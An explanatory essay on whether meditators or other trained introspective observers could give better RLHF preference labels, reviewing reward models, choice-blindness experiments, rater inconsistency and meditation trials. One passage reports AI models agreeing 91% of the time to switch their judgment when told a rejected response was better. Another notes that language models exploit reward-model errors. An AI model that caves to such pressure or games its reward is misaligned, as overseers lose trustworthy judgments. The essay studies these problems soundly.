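# Can trained introspective observers improve human oversight and preference labeling?

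## What is a preference label, and what is a trained introspective observer?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgments. They show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like the preferred one. The record of the rater's choice is a preference label. A trained introspective observer is someone who has practiced a method of attending to and reporting their own mental states, for instance through years of meditation.

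A rater who picks one answer over another is reporting something about their own mind, and people often know little about how they reach such judgments. If practice makes people better at reporting what goes on in their minds, perhaps trained introspective observers should do some of the rating, at least where no fact settles which answer is better. No study appears to have tried this, so the case for it rests on evidence from other tasks.

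### From the rater's screen to the model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help saying no to their brother, who has asked to borrow money again. Response A is a two-line refusal. Response B is longer and warmer and offers to go through the brother's budget with him. A rater sees the user's message and both responses and has to choose between them.

Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes several versions of this screen. Some let the rater grade the strength of the preference, either on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or, in early work at the AI company Anthropic, on an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Before training, developers usually reduce the answer to which draft was "chosen" and which was "rejected", so the label doesn't record why the rater preferred one draft or by how much. The label is also purely relative, so the chosen draft may be bad as long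 as the rater found the other one worse.

Developers then use the label in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward responses that a second model predicts raters would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Next they train the second model, called the reward model, on preference labels. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, a score for how good a response is. Finally, developers use those scores to train the first language model.

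Scores and labels are different kinds of thing, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects them. Write $x$ for the user's message and $r(x, A)$ for the score of response A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the short refusal 0.5 and the warm letter 1.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will pick the warm letter. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks the warm letter, the penalty is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater picks the short refusal, the penalty is 1.31, and training narrows the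 gap by a much larger amount. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 100.5 and 101.5 would give the same prediction.

That 73% can arise in two ways. Out of a hundred raters, seventy-three may firmly prefer the warm letter and twenty-seven the short one. Or all hundred may be wavering, each with about a 73% chance of picking the warm letter. With one label from each rater, the reward model gets the same data in both cases. Better self-knowledge might reduce the wavering. There is no obvious reason it should reduce the firm disagreement, and a training program that did so would be changing people's values, or at least their answers.

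In the last stage, the language model writes responses to many messages, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from its earlier version, because the reward model only estimates what raters like, and training too hard on its scores teaches the language model to exploit its mistakes. Through this process, a rater's click about a brother's loan slightly changes how the model answers everyone.

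Developers get preference labels from AI models as well as from people, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. It is therefore unknown how much of a current chatbot's behavior a better panel of human raters could change.

### Judgments of fact and judgments of value

Some comparisons have an answer that anyone can look up. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on AI models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer. If the rater had chosen wrongly, someone else could have caught the mistake by checking the news.

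Nobody can look up which letter to the brother is better. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Value-laden feedback means judgments like these, which are about what is good, harmful, fair or appropriate rather than about checkable facts.

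The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth. Raters judge under instructions and time pressure, and within a culture. They may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone, and two reasonable raters may disagree. One known fault is prefix bias, in which the first words of a response influence the choice too much. When the question is factual, a checker can find the resulting errors afterwards. For the letter to the brother, most of the evidence is the rater's own sense of which response is better, so an influence the rater fails to notice goes straight into the label. This is the best reason to think introspection could matter to rating.

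Introspection cannot settle whose judgment a rater should give. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. In "extension", they should answer as the designers would. In "evidence", they help to establish something independent of the designers, either a fact or the standards of a community. In "authority", they have some right to decide because they are a representative sample of the public. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Screening raters for agreement makes sense under extension, but it would be perverse under authority, where raters are supposed to represent the public.

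Yet the same researchers told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own conscience. Even a rater who knew their own views perfectly could be unsure whether to base the label on them. Coyne suspects that vagueness like this explains some of the low agreement between raters in published work.

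Labeling is only one part of human oversight, which broadly means people reviewing, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) centers its definition of oversight on monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. Its examples come mostly from hospitals. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for gradual decline across many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order a retraining.

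Some writers define oversight more narrowly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) limits the term to the supervision of a running system by someone outside its normal chain of decisions, and interprets Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires oversight of high-risk systems, the same way. By this definition, preference labeling is not oversight because it happens during training. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) allows that oversight can happen at any stage of a system's life, though it focuses on running systems. The difference between the two jobs matters more than whether both are called oversight. A rater compares two finished texts, while an overseer in a hospital has to notice the one output that needs stopping among many ordinary ones. An improvement in one job would not automatically carry over to the other.

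### Introspection and two ways to train it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a means of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states. Discovering that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror does not count. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, and no simple definition is widely accepted. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, distinguishes it from perception, which concerns the outside world, and from interoception, the perception of the body's inner state, such as heartbeat or breathing.

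In the late nineteenth century, introspection was psychology's main method, and its advocates published guidelines for doing it rigorously. According to Sackur, psychologists came to disagree about whether a thought can occur without any mental image. Both camps could appeal only to introspection, so the dispute became "my introspection against yours", and by the 1920s the method had collapsed. Research on introspection resumed in the early 2000s, and its most successful experiments asked people how confident they were in a decision, then compared their confidence with whether the decision was right. This comparison provided the outside check that the earlier dispute lacked. Raters giving value-laden feedback are uncomfortably close to the position of the older psychologists because they also lack such a check.

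A rater who says "I prefer the warm letter" is reporting a present attitude. A rater who adds "because it is kinder" is also making a claim about what caused that attitude, and could be right about the preference but wrong about its cause. Even reports of the preference are open to doubt. In experiments on choice blindness, people fail to notice when an option they rejected is presented to them as the one they chose.

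Meditation is a family of practices for regulating attention and awareness, usually by watching one's own thoughts, feelings and bodily sensations. *Meditation and complexity* sorts most of them into focused attention, which keeps the mind on one object such as the breath, and open monitoring, which follows whatever comes up from moment to moment.

Structured interviewing brings in a second person. Its best-developed form is the elicitation interview, also called the micro-phenomenological interview, in which the interviewer guides someone back to one specific moment and asks how it went, not why. The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch devised it for education and for analyzing professional practice, and Claire Petitmengin later adapted it for cognitive science (Heimann, Boelsbjerg and colleagues, 2022, *The lived experience of remembering a ‘good’ interview*).

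### Accuracy, stability, agreement and validity

"Better self-reports" can mean at least four things, and a method that improves one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain measurement using the example of a person's height, which can be extended to cover all four.

Introspective accuracy is how well a self-report matches an independent measure of the mental or bodily state it describes. We can judge a self-reported height in the same way. If Ann writes on a dating site that she is 175 centimeters tall and a tape measure gives 170, her report is off by five centimeters. An independent measure exists for a heartbeat, but it is hard to say what would count as one for "I find this letter kinder."

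Ann gives her height as 175 every time anybody asks. Her report is stable, meaning that the same person gives the same answer under equivalent conditions, but it is wrong. A report that changes may also be correct. Jacobs and Wallach point out that people shrink as they age, and a rater may likewise have changed their mind for a good reason.

Ann's friends will all say she is 175 because they have all heard it from her, so their agreement comes from a single source. If her employer wants to order a desk that fits her, it needs her seated height, so even her correct standing height, 170, is the wrong number to send. Sending it would be a failure of validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it was meant to capture. Labels on letters to brothers could likewise be stable and unanimous but track length when the developer wanted kindness.

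Stability and agreement are easy to measure because neither requires knowing the truth. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 online workers label 50 short texts in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. One task was judging whether a text was offensive, which is a highly value-laden judgment.

| | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
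|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness task | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Across the four tasks, two raters disagreed on about 33% of the labels, and a single rater differed from their own earlier answer on about 26%. So much of the apparent disagreement between raters could come from individual raters wavering. The sample was small, and the researchers chose texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, so labels on ordinary texts would probably be more consistent. The raters also labeled single texts rather than pairs of AI responses. Still, the result gives some idea of how much room there might be for improvement, and it shows that asking the same people again can help distinguish wavering from firm disagreement.

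### The proposal as a chain of three claims

The case for using trained introspective observers as raters needs three things to be true.

1. Training improves self-reports.
2. Better self-reports give better value judgments.
3. A panel of people with such training gives better feedback than the alternatives.

Each can fail while the others hold. Training might make people more fluent and more certain in describing their minds without making their descriptions more accurate, so there would be no improvement to carry over to labeling. Or it might make the descriptions more accurate without improving the labels, since a rater with bad values can report them accurately. A rater may also see that they like the warm letter because it reminds them of their own brother, and still have no better idea of what this user should send.

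The claim about the panel depends on what else the money could buy. Lambert estimates that a small contract for preference labels costs around $500,000, with the labels often delivered over about six weeks. The same budget could pay for more raters, several labels for each pair, or experts in the question's subject. If the raters' standing comes from representing the public, as in the role Coyne calls authority, then choosing them for an unusual kind of training reduces that standing, however well they know themselves.

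The panel could also do well for reasons unrelated to introspection. People who complete months of meditation training are perhaps just patient, and patient people may read both answers in full before choosing one. If that explained the panel's results, a developer could hire patient readers without training them to meditate.

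## How much do raters know about their own preferences?

In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), passersby in a mall chose between four identical pairs of stockings and then explained their choice. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that nobody mentioned position. They talked about differences they believed they had seen.

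Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no access to the processes behind their choices. Vogel (2024) explains in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* that they thought people infer a likely cause from general beliefs about why anyone would choose such a thing. Someone explaining why they prefer a pair of stockings would therefore think of its softness, which is a sensible reason, and not of its position on the right.

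A preference label records only the rater's choice, so a mistaken explanation of that choice doesn't affect the label. But position changed people's choices without their knowing, which is worrying for RLHF. Developers can deal with position by shuffling which response appears on which side, but shuffling doesn't remove the influence of a response's length or confident tone.

In 2005 a team led by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall tested whether people keep track of what they chose. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and picked the one they preferred. The experimenter then handed them that photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at once and about a quarter in all, counting those they mentioned later. When they missed a swap, an effect called choice blindness, they usually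 explained why they liked the face they had just rejected.

### The swap experiment with AI responses

Wu adapted the experiment to preference labeling. Fifty paid participants recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the rater to justify the choice. Four of those ten pages showed the response the rater had rejected. The pages didn't label the response as A or B or show the other response.

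Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 raters objected to none. One rater compared two answers to why Lucifer is known as the morning star and picked the one about the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the rater praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu also had AI models sort the justifications by which response they described, and checked the results by hand.

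| What the rater wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the response the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped-in response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Praise too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 69 justifications that fit the original choice are hard to explain as simple blindness. Wu attributes them to implicit memory. A more mundane explanation is that these raters already had their reasons in mind and typed them without rereading the page. In that case, they remembered their choice but didn't see that someone had changed it. Only the 42 justifications in the next row, about a fifth of the total, clearly show a rater adopting the wrong response.

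Another reason for caution is that these raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin flips would have agreed about 50% of the time. Either many of the pairs were nearly tied or many of the raters were skimming. It is easy to lose track of a choice that hardly mattered to you, but that doesn't imply you would lose track of one you cared about.

### Failing to notice, or failing to object

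Nine of Wu's raters didn't object to any of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out late, or noticed at the time and kept quiet.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen in surprise, to check whether they noticed swaps they didn't object to. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between color photographs and each saw eight swaps. They objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs. Participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs, with less than one false pick per person on average. Ten participants had never objected, yet they identified about as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of the ten explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.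 Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person objected.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as in 2005, and the results were less clear. The 23 participants objected to 59.8% of the swaps, but of the 68 they had let pass, they could later pick out only 20. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the unreported swaps, with 83% for the photographs and 29% for the faces. Participants' pupils widened even for swapped faces that they neither reported nor remembered. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have reacted to a mismatch they were unaware of, and pupil size alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers acknowledge that some of their comparisons had few trials and that a memory test is an indirect measure of what people noticed at the time.

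Telling people about the swaps in advance can help distinguish those who notice a swap but don't mention it from those who don't notice. Vogel did this with 200 online participants who chose between faces. Those who weren't told about the swaps missed 58% of them, while those told to look out for swaps still missed 24%. Some of these remaining misses may have occurred because people forgot an unfamiliar face, not because they didn't know their own taste.

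People also object more readily when they have reason to distrust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, interrupted 53 students with a fake Windows error, which an actor playing a researcher then fixed either confidently or ineptly. Of those who had watched the inept researcher, 44% objected to the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had watched the confident one. The difference had faded by the last swap. In two further experiments, one of them online with 442 people, the researchers gave participants hints about the team's competence before the start, and again the effect was brief. In both, people with low expectations of the team also objected slightly more often when nobody had swapped anything. This suggests they had become more willing to complain, but not necessarily better at noticing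 swaps.

Personality has been a poor predictor of who objects to a swap. Marchant and colleagues write that compliance and the wish to look good have consistently failed to explain who detects one, though Grassi and colleagues call the results mixed. A developer therefore probably couldn't find self-aware raters with a personality questionnaire. Confidence is a better predictor, since in both pupil experiments people were more likely to object if they had been sure of their original choice.

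These results matter for training because there is a simpler remedy than meditation for raters who notice a mismatch but say nothing. The developer can add a button for reporting it and tell them that mistakes happen. Training could help more if people really lose track of their choices. One encouraging result is that detection rose from 33% to 80% when Claire Petitmengin's team added an elicitation interview to the swap experiment.

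### From missed swaps to wrong labels

In ordinary labeling, nobody swaps the rater's choice. Even a rater who would have missed a swap has clicked on the response they preferred at that moment, and that click goes into the training data. Wu argues that silent noticing makes no practical difference, because raters who notice a swap but don't object produce the same corrupted signal as raters who don't notice. That would be true if the pipeline swapped choices. Since it doesn't, the experiment is evidence that raters monitor their own choices weakly, but it doesn't show whether the recorded choices are wrong.

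If raters who accept a swapped response would also choose differently when asked again, missed swaps would be a sign of unreliable labels. Wu leaves testing this to future work. Raters in Abercrombie and colleagues' study changed about a quarter of their answers within two weeks, but the study had no swaps, so it doesn't show whether raters who miss swaps also change their answers more often.

Missed swaps can influence what people choose next. When Vogel's participants saw the same pairs of faces a second time, those who had missed a swap were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. A labeling tool that showed raters a mistaken summary of their earlier answers might therefore affect their later ones.

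Using AI raters might not avoid the problem. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen a response they had actually rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but they could still see their earlier answer in the conversation. When Wu told models that the rejected response was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model agreed 91% of the time. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

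Wu then tested how much wrong labels would harm reward models. Wu took about 160,000 labeled pairs, flipped anywhere from none to half of the labels at random, and trained two small reward models on the results. Wu measured the damage by the average gap between the scores a model gave to preferred and rejected responses. The gap fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. The original labels already contained errors, perhaps 10–15% by Wu's estimate, so the total share of wrong labels at those points was higher.

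A halved gap sounds worse than it is. Suppose that raters prefer the warm letter to the brother with probability $p$, and someone flips a random share $s$ of their labels. The warm letter then wins in the data with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.73$ and a fifth of the labels flipped, $p'$ is about 0.64, and the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1 to 0.57. The warm letter still scores higher, and would until half the labels were wrong. This helps explain why the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu worries that a developer who monitors accuracy alone would miss the damage. That concern is fair, because smaller gaps give the chatbot a weaker push toward the preferred responses. But the small drop in accuracy also means that a reward model can still rank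 most responses correctly when raters waver at random a good deal.

Label errors do more harm when they are concentrated in close pairs. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the signal almost vanished, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. People are also least sure of their preference on close pairs, and so most likely to miss a swap of their choice. Wu's test is a worst case, though, because it reversed every one of the close pairs, and a rater who guessed would reverse only about half of them.

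So self-knowledge would probably be more useful for catching influences that push many raters the same way than for reducing random inconsistency, which more labels can average out.

### The same rater, a different answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested stability more directly by looking for people who had rated the same thing twice. They argue that an answer to a rating task can be any of four things, and illustrate them with scores out of 100 from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback.

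- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter and responds because the task requires it. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together while answering, from whatever stands out at the time. A rater gave 87 and later 54 to a chatbot's noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply can look balanced or evasive, depending on which thought comes first.
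- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or from a rater who misread it. When a chatbot merely repeated the user's question, the same rater gave it 47 once and 1 another time.
- A *genuine preference* reflects an attitude the rater really holds. It may still be unsettled, as with a rater who gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

Developers can test whether a rater's answers are consistent by asking the same question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or comparing answers to different questions about the same value. None of these checks would catch a rater who consistently misunderstands the question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check while judging responses on different qualities.

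It is hard to say from these examples how common such answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM and found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. They chose all 44 because the rater's scores differed by at least 15 points, so the proportions don't describe ordinary labels. They also based their classifications partly on the topic. For example, they counted every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about one. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and they classified three of those as constructed preferences.

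A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often raters score equivalent requests differently. Its 100 raters scored how harmful requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across all raters, the first wording averaged about 80 and the second about 65, so the wording affected the group's average as well as individual scores. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a rater might reasonably see some difference between them.

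Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. They write in their abstract that it also shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the difference between the two halves of the rater pool. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

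The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Since picking either half changed some verdicts, part of the effect may come from changing who votes, regardless of how consistent they are.

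A deeper problem is how this analysis defines consistency. It measures how much a rater's scores vary across different requests on one theme, relative to how much their scores vary in general, rather than comparing their answers to the same request. Suppose one rater gives 95 to every request about cruelty to animals, while another gives 40 to a mild story and 95 to a graphic one. Other things being equal, the second rater counts as less consistent, though they may be the better judge. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. A developer who filtered raters this way might end up with those who make fewer distinctions, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

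They also found that age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent people were. Personality has likewise failed to predict who objects to a swap. A developer would therefore have to find unreliable raters by checking their answers. These checks don't require meditation, so they are an alternative to training as well as a way to test it.

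### Raters in distress

A rater's state of mind could push many labels in the same direction. Some raters spend their days reading about self-harm, abuse and violence. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained distress may lead raters to favor responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If so, a chatbot trained on their labels could become excessively soothing.

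More labels would not fix this. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from distressed raters, and distress raises their chance of choosing a response by $\delta$, the overall chance that the response is chosen rises by $f\delta$. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from distressed raters, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warm letter to the brother. The warm letter's share then rises from 73% to 76%, and it stays there however many more labels the developer buys under the same conditions.

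Shared working conditions would also make the data less informative than they look. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within each group, provide about as much information as 48 unconnected raters. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't enlarge it.

Nobody has tested the hypothesis on preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk claim no direct evidence for it, and their calculations use illustrative numbers. They cite evidence of psychological strain in related work, mainly content moderation, and propose a pilot study. Their most direct prediction is that raters will increasingly prefer validating responses as their exposure to distressing material builds up. Testing this would require records that AI companies keep private.

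Even if the effect is real, introspection might be only a partial remedy. A rater who notices that they are upset can stop for the day, but they may still not know which way their distress is biasing their choice between two letters. Shorter shifts or less exposure to disturbing material would address the cause of the distress.

### Which errors could better introspection reduce?

The errors described so far have different causes, and knowing oneself better would help with only some of them.

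| Source of error | Example | Could better introspection reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unnoticed influence | A rater prefers the warm letter because it is longer | Possibly, if the influence can be felt |
| No real opinion | A rater scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 | Yes, if the rater is allowed to skip |
| Distress | A shaken rater wants every answer to be comforting | In part |
| Carelessness | A rater gives a middling score to a reply that only repeats the question | Only if the training also improves attention |
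| Unclear instructions | Two raters understand "helpful" differently | Barely |
| Real disagreement | Two raters want different things from a chatbot on political questions | No |
| Missing knowledge | A rater can't tell that a medicine dose is wrong | No, but it may reveal the gap |

The proposal to train raters depends most on influences they don't notice, which are also the hardest to judge. Some of these may produce a feeling that a practiced observer could catch, such as brief relief at a friendly opening line. Others may leave nothing to observe. If the position of the stockings affected people before anything reached awareness, closer introspection would not have revealed it. They could have learned of it only from outside, for example from a researcher who told them that people tend to favor the item on the right. A short warning about known biases would help more with such influences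 than a meditation course would.

Non-attitudes are more promising, because the rater only has to recognize that they don't care. But recognizing this doesn't change the data if the interface forces a choice. To benefit from this self-knowledge, a developer would have to offer a tie or "no preference" button, which might reduce arbitrary choices even among untrained raters.

Training raters in introspection can do little about unclear instructions or real disagreement. Raters can't learn what the developer meant by "helpful" by examining themselves, and two people with different values may disagree more sharply after careful self-examination than before.

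Introspection helps only partly when a rater lacks knowledge. A rater who doesn't know the safe dose of a medicine won't learn it by examining their feelings about two answers. But if they can tell that they are guessing, they can say so, and the developer can send the answers to a pharmacist.

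## Does meditation make people better judges of their own accuracy?

Confidence experiments provide some of the most rigorous evidence on whether meditation improves introspection, because psychologists can check whether people know when they are guessing. But these experiments use questions with right answers, so they are very different from feedback that depends on value judgments.

### Telling knowledge from guesses

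A common experiment uses word lists. Participants study some words, then see a longer list in which half the words are new. For each word they answer "old" or "new" and rate their confidence. Suppose Ruth sees 100 old words and 100 new ones. She says "old" to 75 of the old words, and also to 25 of the new ones. Psychologists express her skill as a number called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

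Here $H$ is the share of old words Ruth calls old, $F$ is the share of new words she calls old, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. $z(0.75)$ is 0.67 and $z(0.25)$ is −0.67, so her $d'$ is about 1.35. Someone who guessed every time would have a $d'$ of about zero, even if they tended to say "old".

Paul and Ruth get the same number of words right. Each gives high confidence to 118 of 200 answers, spread evenly between "old" and "new", but Paul's confidence is less informative.

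| | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence when right | 100 of 150 | 94 of 150 |
| High confidence when wrong | 18 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Skill ($d'$) | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| What confidence reveals (meta-$d'$) | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | 1.0 | 0.5 |

To calculate meta-$d'$, researchers imagine an ideal observer whose confidence uses all the evidence behind their answers. They work out how skilled that observer would have to be for their confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the participant's does. Ruth's confidence fits an observer with a $d'$ of 1.35, which is her own skill. Paul's fits an observer with half his skill. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio of the two numbers:

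$$\text{metacognitive efficiency} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

The division matters because people with good memories find it easier to tell a clear recollection from a hunch, so a better memory could otherwise be mistaken for better self-knowledge. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance if people realize just after answering that they made a mistake. It is meant to be independent of how confident someone is overall, so a timid person and a boastful one can have the same efficiency.

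Doubling the ratio makes less practical difference than readers might expect. If an expert rechecked all 82 low-confidence answers from each person, the expert would catch 32 of Ruth's 50 mistakes and 26 of Paul's, compared with about 20 from rechecking 82 answers at random. Doubling Paul's efficiency would therefore help the expert catch six more mistakes in 200 answers.

Efficiency also depends on the task. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, efficiency averaged 0.97 on a short visual task and 0.77 on a longer one. People varied widely on both, with standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.38, so a small trial could easily miss a modest improvement or show one that is only noise.

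### Two weeks of meditation or nutrition

Baird, Mrazek and colleagues (2014) ran the first randomized trial of whether meditation makes people better judges of their own accuracy, reported in *Domain-Specific Enhancement of Metacognitive Ability Following Meditation Training*. They randomly assigned 26 undergraduates to a meditation class and 24 to a nutrition class. Both classes met for 45 minutes four times a week for two weeks. The meditation students practiced keeping their attention on sensations such as the breath, counted up to 21 exhalations and learned to recognize distracting thoughts. They also meditated for 10 to 15 minutes a day at home, while the nutrition students kept food diaries.

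The nutrition class was an active control, a comparison activity of equal length and appeal. The researchers told all the students that the study compared two equally good programs for improving mental performance, so students in both classes should have expected to improve.

Before and after the classes, students took a memory test like Ruth's, with 160 words to study and 320 to judge. They also took a vision test. Two sets of six striped patches flashed up, and the students had to say which set contained a tilted patch. A computer adjusted the tilt so that everyone was right about 71% of the time.

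On the memory test, metacognitive efficiency rose in the meditation group and didn't change significantly in the nutrition group. The difference between these changes was statistically significant ($F(1,40) = 4.98$, $p \approx 0.03$), meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the two classes had the same effect. The meditators got better at knowing which of their answers to trust, but they didn't remember the words any better. Their average $d'$ was 1.38 before the class and 1.36 after it.

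On the vision test, meditation made no difference to how well confidence tracked accuracy ($F(1,41) = 0.10$). Baird and colleagues had expected a general improvement, but found one only on the memory test. Testing two tasks also made a positive result more likely by chance. A strict correction for this would require a $p$-value below 0.025, which the memory result narrowly misses.

Uneven dropout is another weakness. After the first tests, one person assigned to meditation and five assigned to nutrition skipped the classes or quit after the first one. Baird and colleagues found no sign that the dropouts had preferred the other class. Still, if the five who left the nutrition group would have improved more than those who stayed, their absence would exaggerate the benefit of meditation. The memory result is based on 42 people, after two more were excluded for near-chance memory scores.

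In the trial, students whose confidence tracked their accuracy on the memory test were no more likely than others to show the same skill on the vision test. The correlation was 0.01 before the classes and 0.04 after them. This finding was less prominent than others in the trial, but it matters more for choosing raters. If these two skills are unrelated, there is little reason to assume that either predicts how well a rater knows why one letter seems kinder than another.

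### Thoughts, bodies and longer practice

In *Meditation focused on self-observation of the body impairs metacognitive efficiency* (2019), Schmidt, Reyes and colleagues tried to find out which part of meditation helps. They divided the exercises of Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction, a widely used eight-week course, into two programs. One trained people to watch their thoughts, and the other trained them to attend to their bodies, for example by moving their attention from one body part to the next. The researchers randomly assigned 27 people who had never meditated to one of the programs, but later dropped three from the analysis because of a technical problem.

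Schmidt and colleagues predicted that watching thoughts would raise metacognitive efficiency. It rose from 1.03 to 1.15, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In the body group, efficiency fell significantly, from 1.10 to 0.93. They suggest that these participants had learned to turn their attention away from their own thinking.

The two programs seemed to have different effects, but it is unclear whether body practice did any harm. Everyone in the trial meditated, so we can't tell how scores would have changed over the eight weeks without meditation. The body group also started with a higher average score, so some of its decline may be a return to a more typical score. The result comes from combining a vision test with a memory test, and neither test showed a significant effect alone.

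Attention to the body may not have been the problem either. Baird's students spent much of their practice on the sensations of breathing, which are also bodily, and their efficiency for memory went up. But they practiced more often, with four classes a week instead of one, and also learned to notice when their minds had wandered.

*Mindfulness Experience and Metacognitive Monitoring in Young Meditation Practitioners*, a conference report by Bryce, Neuenschwander and Eberhart (2026), compared 61 young people who meditated with 63 who didn't. After each round of a task that involved remembering visual and spatial information, participants rated their confidence in their recall. Their confidence tracked their performance fairly well, and equally well in both groups. Among the meditators, no feature of their practice predicted more accurate confidence.

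The practitioners did rate themselves as more mindful. They may have been right, since the questionnaire covers more than confidence in one's memory. But a developer who chose raters by that questionnaire would have gained nothing on this task. A comparison of this size would usually detect a difference of half a standard deviation but could miss a smaller one. Bryce and colleagues also didn't assign people to the groups at random, so some other difference between the groups could have hidden a benefit.

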